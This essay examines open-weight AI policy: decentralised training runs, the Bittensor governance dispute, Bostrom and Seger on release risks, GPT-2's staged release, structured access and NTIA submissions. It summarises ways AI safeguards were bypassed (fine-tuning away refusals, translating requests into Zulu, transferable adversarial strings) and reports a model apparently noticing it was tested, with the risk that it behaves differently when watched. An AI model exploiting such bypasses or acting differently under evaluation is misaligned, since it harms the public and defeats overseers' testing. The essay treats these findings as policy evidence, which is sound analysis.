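Here θ is the shared weights at the start of the round, θ₁ to θₖ are the weights that each of the k machines ends with, Δ is the average difference between θ and those weights, and α sets the size of the update. If one weight starts at 0.50 and two machines move it to 0.46 and 0.42, the differences are 0.04 and 0.08, which average 0.06. With α set to 1, the new shared value is 0.44. DiLoCo's update also carries forward some of the direction of earlier rounds, because this worked better in tests.

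The method saves a lot of time when the model is large. A model with 10 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second. If a training step takes 10 seconds, machines that share after every step train for 10 seconds out of every 170, while machines that share after every 500 steps train for 5,000 seconds out of every 5,160.

| Connection | Time to send 20 GB | Time spent training, sharing every step | Time spent training, sharing every 500 steps |
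|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 160 seconds | 6% | 97% |
| 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed | 44 minutes | 0.4% | 65% |

These figures assume that training stops during each transfer and that each machine sends its weights once. Later methods reduce the delay further. Covenant AI's machines sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded them heavily, and saved the remainder for later rounds. This cut traffic more than 146-fold. The machines trained for 20 minutes at a time, then took about 70 seconds to share their results.

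Douillard and colleagues compared eight machines that shared updates every 500 steps with eight that shared them after every step, using the same amount of computing. The first group's model predicted new text slightly better, with a perplexity (a measure of error) of 15.02 against 15.30. The test used a small model, though, and the largest in the paper had only 400 million weights. Later work that Epoch AI reviewed found that training becomes less efficient as machines are added. Going from one machine to eight wastes about a third of the computing, and Epoch AI roughly projects that 10,000 machines would need six times as much computing as a data centre to get the same result.

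DiLoCo also requires every participant to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers once models get large. Pluralis avoids this by giving each participant only a few of the model's layers. A batch of text passes from one participant to the next, and each does part of the calculation. The participants have to communicate constantly, but Pluralis designed its model so that they exchange about a hundredth of the usual data.

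### The largest runs so far

Four public training runs show how far these methods have come. Three have scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) measured all three scores under the same conditions for their paper *Covenant-72B*.

| Run | Weights | Training text | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
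| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Approved contributors, up to 14 at once | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved contributors | 24.2% on MMLU after its first run |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Open to all with the hardware; up to 20 at once, at least 70 overall | 67.1% on MMLU |
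| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | Open to all with the hardware; about 60 machines at once, 330 overall | Training error close to that of a comparable centralised run |

Covenant-72B is a real advance. It did slightly better on MMLU than Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as much text, but Covenant-72B did worse on tests of everyday common sense. Llama 2 also came out in 2023, so Covenant AI's team had nearly three more years of research to draw on. Consilience scored no better than guessing. Nous Research described that run as a demonstration that the method works and said it would turn to performance next.

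The run also had few participants by the standards of peer production, with 20 at its peak. Covenant AI expected each to supply at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars, a far larger contribution than the small tasks Benkler had in mind. Those 20 contributors supplied roughly 160 chips, whereas Meta used 16,384 older chips to train its largest Llama 3 model.

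Pluralis came closer to his idea. It turned away most data-centre chips, and more than half of the machines used high-end gaming GPUs. Over 40 days, people tried to join from 612 internet addresses. Pluralis admitted 208 and refused the rest, mostly because it had limited the run to about 60 outside machines at a time. The run was 63% as efficient as a data centre. Contributors still needed a fast connection and 80 gigabytes of memory, several times what an ordinary home computer has.

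Some kinds of training are easier to divide among many machines. After a model has learned from text, developers often have it attempt problems and reward the attempts that succeed. Generating the attempts takes most of the computation, and many machines can do it with little communication between them. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, but the project started from an open-weight model made by Alibaba, so the volunteers still depended on a large company for most of the training.

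In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computing of the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B did not close the gap. By the usual rule of thumb it took about 5 × 10²³ operations, within the range Epoch AI had considered. The computing used in decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the leading companies. At those rates decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but rapid growth is easier from a small base. Epoch AI does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

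Epoch AI uses earlier networks to estimate how large decentralised training could become. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days, and one with as much funding as Bitcoin could match the largest training runs of 2025. Epoch AI concludes that existing networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, a range too wide to be much use as a forecast. It is more confident that the engineering is feasible. Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* likewise argues that no fundamental technical obstacle remains. If so, that leaves the problem of persuading enough people to contribute expensive equipment.

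Donations can get an open project further, at least for now. In September 2026 the Marin project began training a model with 535 billion weights on computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), anyone can follow the training live. The model uses 23 billion of its weights at a time and was to train on 18 trillion tokens, which works out at about five times the computing used to train Covenant-72B. Marin is more open than most companies' models, but it depends on one rich family's generosity, and decentralised training is supposed to end that sort of dependence.

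### Paying and checking contributors

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), also at Pluralis, doubt that people will spend so much without a return. They argue that contributors can share in a model's income only if users have to pay to use it, and that nobody will pay if every contributor can keep a copy.

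Some researchers propose splitting the model so that no participant ever holds all of it. A participant might still collect every piece by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. The network therefore regularly scrambles the connections between neighbouring pieces, without changing the whole model's answers, so that pieces collected at different times don't fit together. In the researchers' tests, getting mismatched pieces to work together took at least 60% of the text needed to train the model from scratch.

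This plan gives up open weights to spread ownership. The code and data could be public, but nobody could download the model, run it privately or keep a version after the network changed it. Stallman's objection to programs on other people's servers would apply in full, even if thousands of people owned the servers. Covenant AI instead published its weights under the Apache licence, so it had to pay contributors from a source other than sales of the model.

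That source was Bittensor's coins. Because anyone with the hardware could join and earn them, Covenant AI needed a way to detect people who did poor work or none. It used a system called Gauntlet, which runs a series of checks in each round:

- It confirms that a contributor is active and working from the current version of the model.
- It applies some of the contributors' updates to the model and measures whether the model then predicts a small sample of text better.
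- It compares the improvement on text assigned to that contributor with the improvement on other text. Someone who improves the other text more has probably copied a rival's work, and gets a negative score.
- It keeps a ranking over time, so that one lucky round counts for little, and accepts only the best updates.
- It scales the accepted updates so that no single one can dominate the average.

On average, about 24 contributors submitted updates in each round and Gauntlet accepted about 17. The quality of the finished model suggests that the checks worked against laziness and copying. They offer less protection against sabotage, because a contributor who trained on the assigned text but also taught the model some hidden bad behaviour might still improve its predictions and collect the reward.

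Payment in coins failed more visibly when a dispute broke out over control of the network. On 9 April 2026, a month after the paper on Covenant-72B came out, Covenant AI left Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control through a group of three people who approve changes to the network. Dare said Steeves had cut off Covenant AI's rewards and sold coins to put pressure on it. TAO, Bittensor's coin, lost 15% of its value within two hours, which also reduced the value of everyone else's earnings on the network.

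Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend rewards. He said he had sold some of his investment in Dare's teams because their subnets were not running, but less than 1% of it (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026). He did not answer the charge about the group of three. Dare had interests of his own. He sold all his coins as he left, according to *The Bittensor Schism* on TAO Daily, a site for Bittensor's followers.

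Steeves said in his defence that his sales had changed the project's rewards in the same way as anyone's trades do. That is itself damaging, because it means that people with more coins have more influence over which Bittensor projects get paid, and a network's founders usually have a great many. In the lasting commons Ostrom described, people had a say in the rules because they used the resource, whereas Bittensor gives the most weight to those who have invested the most.

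### Who could stop a run

Most proposals for governing advanced AI depend on training being concentrated in a few very large data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that these are easy to detect and belong to a small number of organisations, so a government can find them and contact their operators. If thousands of people in dozens of countries trained a dangerous model together, inspectors would have no central site to visit, and shutting down some of the machines would slow the training without stopping it. It would also be unclear whom to hold responsible. Covenant AI, for example, could count its contributors only by their blockchain identifiers, which can change hands, so the most precise figure it can give is "at least 70".

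Supporters reply that decentralised training runs have so far been much too small to be dangerous, and that concentrated power is itself a danger. The first point is convincing for now because of the gap in scale, but it gets weaker each year as better methods and chips reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI warns that decentralised training limits which models a government can regulate through data centres, even if the networks never catch up with the leading companies.

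The existing runs also have people in charge. Pluralis calls its system "permissionless", but the company controls which machines may join through a single server that it runs. The server issues each machine a short-lived pass, and the company can remove a machine by refusing to renew its pass. Pluralis also ran every machine that handled the beginning and end of the model. It could have ended the run at any time, and anyone bringing a legal case would have known whom to sue. Nous Research has gone further in decentralising control. According to its *Democratizing AI*, runs on Psyche are coordinated by a smart contract, a program that the computers of a blockchain carry out jointly. If nobody kept the power to change such a contract, an order to the company that wrote it might achieve nothing.

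The reply that an operator can stop a run is awkward for the movement, because it means that the operator controls the run. The safety objection is weak against today's projects because they have not yet achieved what they promise, but it would become much stronger if they did. Large companies may also gain more from distributed training than the movement does. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how one developer could spread a huge run over a dozen sites to find enough electricity. The run would span thousands of kilometres but still have a single owner.

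In a 2025 essay, Buterin proposed a way to stop training without giving anyone sole control over the shutdown. If milder measures such as liability for harm proved insufficient, industrial-scale AI chips would need regular permission from several international bodies to keep running. Withholding permission would cut the world's available computing by 90 to 99% for a year or two. The permission would cover all the chips or none, so no government or company could exempt its own. A network of home GPUs might still escape the requirement, and the Free Software Foundation would presumably object, as it did in California, that the chips' owners would not control the shutdown.

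## The safety community's case for limiting release

Elon Musk argued that many holders of powerful AI would keep one another in check. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom soon replied in detail in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which quoted Musk and examined the long-term effects of openness. The paper mainly covered source code and scientific ideas that developers publish as soon as they have them, and did not discuss weights separately. Bostrom thought this kind of openness would probably do good in the short and medium term, because useful techniques would spread faster and cost less. His doubts concerned the period when someone comes close to building AI that outperforms people at nearly everything.

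### Sharing and racing

Bostrom judged openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to build AI that does what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get whoever holds such AI to use it for the common good.

Openness makes the control problem harder by making the race between developers closer. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them get close to a working system at about the same time. Suppose the leader has a working system and needs another six months to make it controllable. A developer far ahead can take the six months, but one with rivals close behind would lose the lead to somebody less careful. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without safeguards. The same problem arises if safety makes a system slower, since only a developer with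 a comfortable lead can accept a slower system and stay ahead.

On the political problem, Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that one small group will capture the benefits of advanced AI. But he doubted that many AI systems would protect people by restraining one another. Developers who share code will build similar systems, which may all have the same flaw. Some technologies may also heavily favour attack over defence. If a microbe were cheap to engineer but too expensive to defend against, the chance of someone releasing it would grow with the number of people able to make it.

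He leaned towards the view that a tighter race would raise the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, though he called the analysis preliminary. A reader who cares mostly about people alive today might decide differently, because almost 1% of them die each year and faster progress might save some.

Bostrom still wanted laboratories to share safety techniques freely and be open about their goals. He also wanted outsiders to help with safety research, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. A laboratory might even publish its science early on and stop when the danger grew, which is roughly what OpenAI did. But Bostrom pointed out that a laboratory cannot credibly promise to keep sharing if it can reverse its policy.

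### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI first acted on such worries in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on text from 8 million web pages, and the model could continue almost any passage in plausible prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI released a model about 8% of the size and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. It knew other researchers could rebuild GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the matter. It called the decision an experiment and admitted the decision might be wrong.

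Researchers in the field normally shared their trained models. The day after OpenAI announced that it was withholding the full GPT-2 model, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics in natural language processing had reacted mostly with hostility. Some complained that the model was nothing special, others that OpenAI was holding it back for publicity.

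In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing progressively larger versions and studying the effects of each. It gave selected partners early access to the biggest versions. It published the second-smallest version partly because many others could already train something similar. This reasoning was an early use of what researchers now call marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could do without it.

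Some developers outside OpenAI cooperated. Hugging Face decided not to release its large GPT-2 model, according to OpenAI, and the makers of a similar model, GROVER, also held back their largest versions. Connor Leahy, later a founder of EleutherAI, reconstructed GPT-2 as a student and delayed releasing his copy. But in August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had rebuilt the full model at Brown University and put the weights online. They noted that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy. *How to Share Dangerous AI* describes the two lead researchers as graduate students with no background in language modelling, and says OpenAI knew of five other groups with their own copies.

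OpenAI released the full GPT-2 weights in November. In a survey by its partners at Cornell, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the next size down. Another partner had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the model's output, a rate the company considered too low to rely on. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse but conceded that it could not know of every threat. According to MIT Technology Review, the company concluded that staged release was worth repeating.

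The fears about GPT-2 were premature. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) noted that anyone could by then train a comparable model for about $20. It linked to an essay by Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019, reflecting that a person can be right about what is coming and still badly misjudge when. The GPT-2 case offers little guidance on how to handle a model that could do serious damage, but it does show how fragile voluntary delay is, since several groups' restraint lasted only until one team disagreed.

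### The argument against irreversible release

The worst people feared from GPT-2 was a flood of deceptive text, but by 2023 safety researchers were more concerned about weapons. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Elizabeth Seger and her colleagues, many of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the fullest case for withholding some weights. They used "open source" for any model that people can download free of charge, whatever its licence, because a licence would not stop someone planning mass murder. Their argument therefore does not depend on the distinctions that divided the Open Source Initiative from its critics.

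Advocates of limiting release begin from the fact that a developer cannot take back published weights. If somebody later discovers that a model helps people design a pathogen, the copies remain. A corrected version may not help much. People install ordinary software updates because the updates fix faults that could hurt them, but a safety update usually stops a model from doing something, so anyone who wants that ability will keep the old version.

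Users can also remove the safeguards. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, came with a content filter that anyone could disable by deleting one line of code. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but others can fine-tune it to undo that training or add new abilities. Open weights may even make other models easier to attack. Researchers used two open-weight models to find strings of characters that also made closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic comply with harmful requests.

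A company that keeps a model on its servers can inspect the examples customers use for fine-tuning and close suspicious accounts, but a developer cannot monitor people who run their own copies. Many people may do so, because running a model costs far less than training one. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train the largest Llama 2 model, which anyone could run on rented chips for about $4 an hour.

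Their last premise was that some models would be able to cause extreme harm, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by breaking into the systems that run a power grid. They thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models might be that dangerous, though they did not claim that any model available in 2023 was.

Once a model's weights can be downloaded, the developer cannot reverse the release or monitor how the model is used, and anyone can modify it. This is true even of harmless models, so it justifies withholding weights only when a model could do extreme harm, and the case depends on judging correctly which models could. An open source advocate will answer that public access also helps defenders find and fix faults. Seger and colleagues accept this for ordinary software, where a patch usually removes the fault completely, but they tentatively doubt it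 for AI, where researchers often cannot find the cause of a fault or fully correct it.

Their recommendations are also more moderate than critics sometimes imply. They think open source has done much more good than harm so far, and that developers should withhold only some highly capable models, "at least initially", until society has better defences. They recommend that before any release, testers try fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes, as an attacker would. They want governments to enforce these assessments where the stakes are high, but warn that companies might use safety as an excuse to hold off competitors.

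### Access without the weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access that developers can give to a model, from fully closed to fully open. Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, treats the choice of level as a trade-off between spreading power and controlling risk.

| Level | What people outside the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly, though they may use a product that contains the model | DeepMind's Gopher |
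| Staged | Use smaller or earlier versions while the developer studies the risks | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Put requests to the model through a website or app | Midjourney |
| Programming interface (API) | Build products on the model and sometimes fine-tune it | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and change the model privately | Meta's OPT |
| Fully open | Examine the data and code as well, and try to rebuild the model | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BLOOM |

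Towards the bottom of the table, outsiders can study a model more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over its use. The scale measures what people can obtain, not what the licence permits, so BLOOM counts as fully open even though its licence forbids some uses. The intermediate levels depend on good security. Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

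The safety community's preferred middle course is structured access. Shevlane (2022) notes in *Structured Access* that model weights are both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer can therefore let people use the model without giving them the weights. The developer sets rules about who may use the model and for what, and prevents users from altering or copying it to get around the rules. Laboratories that make DNA to order similarly screen requests for dangerous sequences.

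Shevlane argues that publishing only part of a model does not allow good uses while preventing bad ones. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Anyone who found substitute code online could run the chatbot for any purpose, and no one else could run it at all.

His leading example of structured access is OpenAI's paid service for GPT-3, which had provoked the founders of EleutherAI. He grants that OpenAI's motives were partly commercial, but argues that structured access need not concentrate power in companies, because a government or another outside body could decide who gets access. Stallman's objection to hosted software would apply even then.

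Seger and colleagues look for safer ways to get three benefits that people expect from open source. One is public scrutiny, which they suggest replacing with staged releases, outside auditors, and rewards for people who report faults. OpenAI tried such rewards for ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, but learned little from them that its own testers had not already found. Because a developer may choose a friendly auditor, Seger and colleagues also propose making audits compulsory for potentially dangerous models and publishing the findings or sending them to a regulator.

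To replace the progress outsiders make by building on a model, developers could approve add-ons or give vetted partners copies with hidden marks that would help trace a leak. They could also give scientists deeper access through a research interface. But a developer that grants access can steer research, a problem Seger and colleagues call "independence by permissions". They would let a body that includes several interested groups decide who gets access.

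The third benefit they discuss is wider control over AI. They argue that publishing weights helps more people develop AI but gives the public little say in how companies or governments use it. To give the public more say, they suggest citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, regulation by elected governments, and a "golden share" in each company, which a trust would hold for the public and which could outvote all other shares. They would spread the profits through taxes or binding promises by companies.

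These proposals address public control more directly than releasing weights does, but most of them need the consent of companies or governments, which can later withdraw it. Published weights can't be recalled, which alarms safety researchers but is part of the reason open weights appeal to people who distrust the companies.

### The unilateralist's curse

Leaving each developer to decide for itself creates a further problem, even if all of them are careful and mean well. Suppose ten developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if released, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. Each one decides correctly with a probability of 0.95. The chance that all ten do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60, which leaves a chance of about 40% that at least one releases the model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and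 the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the general formula:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Here p is each developer's chance of making the mistake, N is the number of developers, and P is the chance that at least one makes it.

| Developers able to release | Chance that at least one does so, if p is 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

The most optimistic member of the group decides, even though the group's average judgement may be excellent. The formula assumes that developers make their mistakes independently, but they read the same research and run similar tests, so they will often be right or wrong together, which lowers the figure. If they always agreed, the figure would stay at 5% however many developers there were. But the model also leaves out profit and rivalry, which give developers reasons to release even when they have doubts.

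Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. Developers can pool their evidence before deciding. They can demand stronger evidence of safety when many others could make the same choice. Or they can accept a group decision even when they disagree with it, as American biologists did in 1974 when they paused some genetic engineering until a conference had agreed on guidelines.

One objection is that progress often comes from people who ignore the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, and that history does not clearly favour it. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to a specific harm. One reader replied that past mavericks could not have ended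 civilisation by mistake.

The post is right about where the burden of proof lies. The calculation assumes that release would be harmful, so it cannot show whether that is true. When a release would do good, many independent developers are an advantage, because one of them will probably go ahead. The unilateralist's curse is a good reason for a shared rule about models that careful testing has found dangerous, but a poor reason for a general presumption against open weights.

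### Disagreement among safety researchers

The safety community has never been united on openness. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that the community's members disagreed about how much of AI research should be open, and that many people had good reason to fear concentrating the power to build very advanced AI and choose its values. Some members worry more about a company or government using AI to seize power than about a terrorist with a downloaded model. They see a serious risk in a policy that leaves the best models with a handful of organisations.

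Safety research also needs access to models, and Seger and colleagues explain that how much depends on the kind of work. Researchers who test what a model can do often only need to send it questions. Alignment researchers, who try to make models act on people's intentions and values, usually have to fine-tune them. Interpretability researchers, who study the calculations inside a model, need to see and change nearly everything, which in practice usually means having the weights.

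A closed service can prevent even simple studies. Seger and colleagues quote a team that wanted to measure the effect of one type of training by comparing two families of OpenAI models. The team dropped the comparison because it could not tell whether the families differed in other ways.

Seger and colleagues thought in 2023 that publishing the most capable models would add little to interpretability research, because its methods did not yet work well at that scale and few outsiders could afford to run such models. That argument weakens as the methods improve. Even then, research on abilities that appear only in the largest models required access to them. A reasonable compromise would be to publish weights up to the capability level that testers consider safe and let vetted researchers study the more capable models, but someone would again have to choose the researchers.

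### The Columbia Convening

Advocates of openness have also tried to combine openness with safety. Mozilla and Columbia University organised the 2023 open letter that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety. In November 2024 they brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco, the day before a meeting of government AI safety institutes. The participants wanted to turn the letter's slogan into a programme of work, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports the results.

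François and colleagues started from the view that safety depends at least as much on the whole system as on the model inside it. A company that rents a closed model usually gets content filters with it, while one that builds on open weights has to find and combine its own, often from tools that do not work together. They also mention speech recognition software that invented medical treatments and inserted them in patients' records. Nobody had misused the software, and better testing by the people who installed it might have caught the problem.

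Their roadmap has five priorities:

- giving the people whom AI affects a say in safety work;
- building content filters that will keep up with new kinds of model;
- creating safety tools that the whole field can share;
- developing stronger safeguards for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own;
- widening the lists of harms that developers check for, including harms in other languages and cultures.

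François and colleagues report that the work informed parts of the French government's AI summit in February 2025. The roadmap would help most with accidents and careless use, because a clinic or a school wants its filters to work. It also uses a strength of open models, since outsiders can inspect the safeguards and adapt them to languages that a large company might neglect.

The roadmap from François and colleagues does much less to stop the person Seger and colleagues have in mind, who downloads a model to cause harm and would remove the filter. François and colleagues discuss bioterrorism among other intentional harms, but a better shared filter protects only people who choose to use it. They came from companies, universities and civil society groups, including Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, and none of the organisations listed works mainly on catastrophic risk. The two sides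 could adopt nearly all of the roadmap and still disagree about whether to publish the weights of a model that might help someone build a weapon.

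## What each side told the US government

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. A foundation model is one that people can adapt to many tasks. The order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception.

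In February 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, asked the public about 40 questions in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), with replies due by 27 March. It asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and other software, whether anyone can regain control of weights after a release, and what lessons open source software offers. Respondents who cited open source may only have been answering that last question, so their citations are weaker evidence of the movement's influence than they appear.

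NTIA counted 332 comments, while the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives the number as 362. Nearly all the comments the Initiative chose to summarise favour openness. EleutherAI, for instance, warned that restrictions would have major drawbacks and achieve comparatively little. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told NTIA to distrust claims of risk made by AI companies that wanted protection from competitors.

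### What the respondents assumed

Four of the submissions make the case for openness in some detail. The longest is from the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group, which also organised a joint letter with Mozilla, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). The letter's 23 signatories include Creative Commons, EleutherAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Open Source Initiative. The Open Source Initiative also sent its own reply, published as *OSI’s responds to NTIA on widely available AI models* (2024). The fourth submission is from Hugging Face.

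The other side included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley (MIRI, 2024), which works on the risk that people will lose control of AI more capable than themselves. Biosecurity specialists wrote the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was more concerned with rival states than with losing control of AI in his *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024). OpenAI (2024) took a position between the two sides.

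| Submission | Baseline for risk | Who must show what | Can a release be undone? | Do defenders gain? | Worst danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Democracy & Technology | Closed models, the internet, small specialised models | Supporters of restrictions must show added harm | No | Probably against hackers, but not certainly | Ranks none; finds least evidence for loss of control |
| Mozilla and CDT's joint letter | Closed models and existing technology | Supporters of restrictions must show added harm | Not addressed | Open research improves security | Names none; uses disinformation as its example |
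| Open Source Initiative | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Open research improves security | Names none |
| Hugging Face | Other software, closed services, human labour | Lists conditions under which open weights are riskier | Partly, by removing files from platforms | Wider access helps people find flaws | Ranks none; stresses tools built for abuse |
| MIRI | Whether the model could do significant harm at all | Developers must be confident that release is safe | No | Safety researchers gain from current models | Loss of human control, possibly extinction |
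| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Existing tools, compared with future models | Government should act where risks exceed benefits | Outsiders can restore what developers left out | Vaccine developers need some access | A pandemic |
| Withers | What rivals could build for themselves | Claims on both sides need testing | No | Hostile states may gain more | Hostile states' use of the models |
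| OpenAI | Existing tools | Developers of the costliest models must test them | No | Yes, if they get access early | Catastrophic risks of several kinds; ranks none |

Most of the openness side wanted NTIA to judge marginal risk. Stanford HAI (2024), a research institute at Stanford University, asked it to compare open models with closed ones or with older technologies such as search engines. To see why the baseline matters, suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success with a search engine, 3% with a closed model and 4% with an open one. Withholding the open model only reduces the chance from 4% to 3%, so that one-point difference is the right figure for judging a restriction. But if officials compare each new open model only with the last one, ten releases that each add a point would raise the chance from 2% to 12% without any of them looking alarming.

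Each side also set a standard of proof that the other could not meet. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted meaningful evidence of added harm before the government imposed any restrictions, arguing that acting on speculation could damage civil liberties and science. Researchers can rarely produce such evidence for an unreleased model. MIRI thought developers should publish weights only if they were confident it would cause no significant harm, and added that no known method could rule out dangerous abilities even in a finished model. For powerful models, MIRI's standard amounts to a ban on publishing weights until the science improves.

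The intermediate positions are easier to put into practice. OpenAI wanted developers to assess any model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, whether or not they planned to release the weights. It wanted to exempt cheap models because testing might take much of their budget. It also said that testers of an open release should try to modify the model as an attacker would. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security did not want export controls on models in 2024, but it wanted the government to have narrow ones ready.

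The sides disagreed less about whether a release can be undone. The Center for Democracy & Technology conceded that nobody can withdraw a model once it is on the open web. Hugging Face was more hopeful, arguing that a platform can drastically reduce a model's availability by adding warnings, restricting downloads or removing it. These measures would help with the abuses Hugging Face emphasised, such as tools for making fake sexual images, because most people who want such a tool will not search far for it. They would do little to prevent a pandemic, because one determined group with an old copy of a model might start one.

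### The same evidence, read differently

Both sides cited the same two experiments on biological weapons. The research institute RAND asked teams to plan an attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were. OpenAI ran a similar study with GPT-4 and found slight improvements, also not statistically significant. The Center for Democracy & Technology concluded that nobody had clearly shown a marginal risk. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that the experts in OpenAI's study scored higher for accuracy on every part of the task when they used GPT-4, and that no study had tested a model trained specifically on virology.

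Both readings are accurate. The results were a good reason not to restrict the models of 2024. But a small study that finds no significant effect cannot rule out a modest one, and the models tested were soon out of date, so the results were a poor basis for predicting what later models would do.

The two sides also emphasized different parts of the same evidence on hacking. In early 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers working for foreign governments had used OpenAI's models. The Center for Democracy & Technology stressed that the hackers had gained only incremental help and had not invented any new kind of attack. OpenAI stressed that it had found the hackers and shut them out, which would have been impossible if they had run the models on their own machines. An open release would probably have done little harm in this case, but OpenAI learned that only because it could monitor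 how the hackers used its models.

The two sides also disagreed about how much safeguards on closed models are worth. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security cited researchers who spent $200 on computing to remove a Llama 2 model's safeguards, so that it would help with virology even when users said they planned to release a bioweapon. Its other example was Evo, a model that designs DNA and proteins. Evo's developers had excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, from its training data. Less than a month after they released the weights, someone fine-tuned Evo on data about a type of virus that infects humans. This type is widely used in gene therapy and the work looks benign, but it showed how easily an outsider can add back what developers deliberately leave out.

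The Center for Democracy & Technology answered that the safeguards on closed models could be bypassed too. Researchers had used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4 on 340 examples, after which it complied with harmful requests 95% of the time. Others got past its safeguards in 79% of attempts by translating the requests into languages such as Zulu. The group acknowledged that Microsoft could adjust its filters after people used one of its tools to make fake sexual images of Taylor Swift, but that no one can do this for copies of an open model.

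They also disagreed about what stops people from making weapons. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that a lack of materials, equipment and skill is a bigger obstacle than a lack of information, so governments should concentrate on laboratories and on companies that make DNA to order. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security agreed that having a plan is far from carrying out an attack, but noted that researchers can now rent automated laboratories remotely and that language models can direct the robots in them. Screening DNA orders makes sense under either view.

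The two sides were furthest apart on loss of control. The Center for Democracy & Technology observed that the main arguments came from philosophers who wrote years before modern language models existed, and that papers on the subject mostly offered theory and anecdotes. It still thought the danger too serious to dismiss. MIRI cited one recent observation, that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had apparently noticed it was being tested. A model that can do this may behave better in tests than it does afterwards, which undermines the kind of evidence the openness side was asking for.

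### Open source as a precedent

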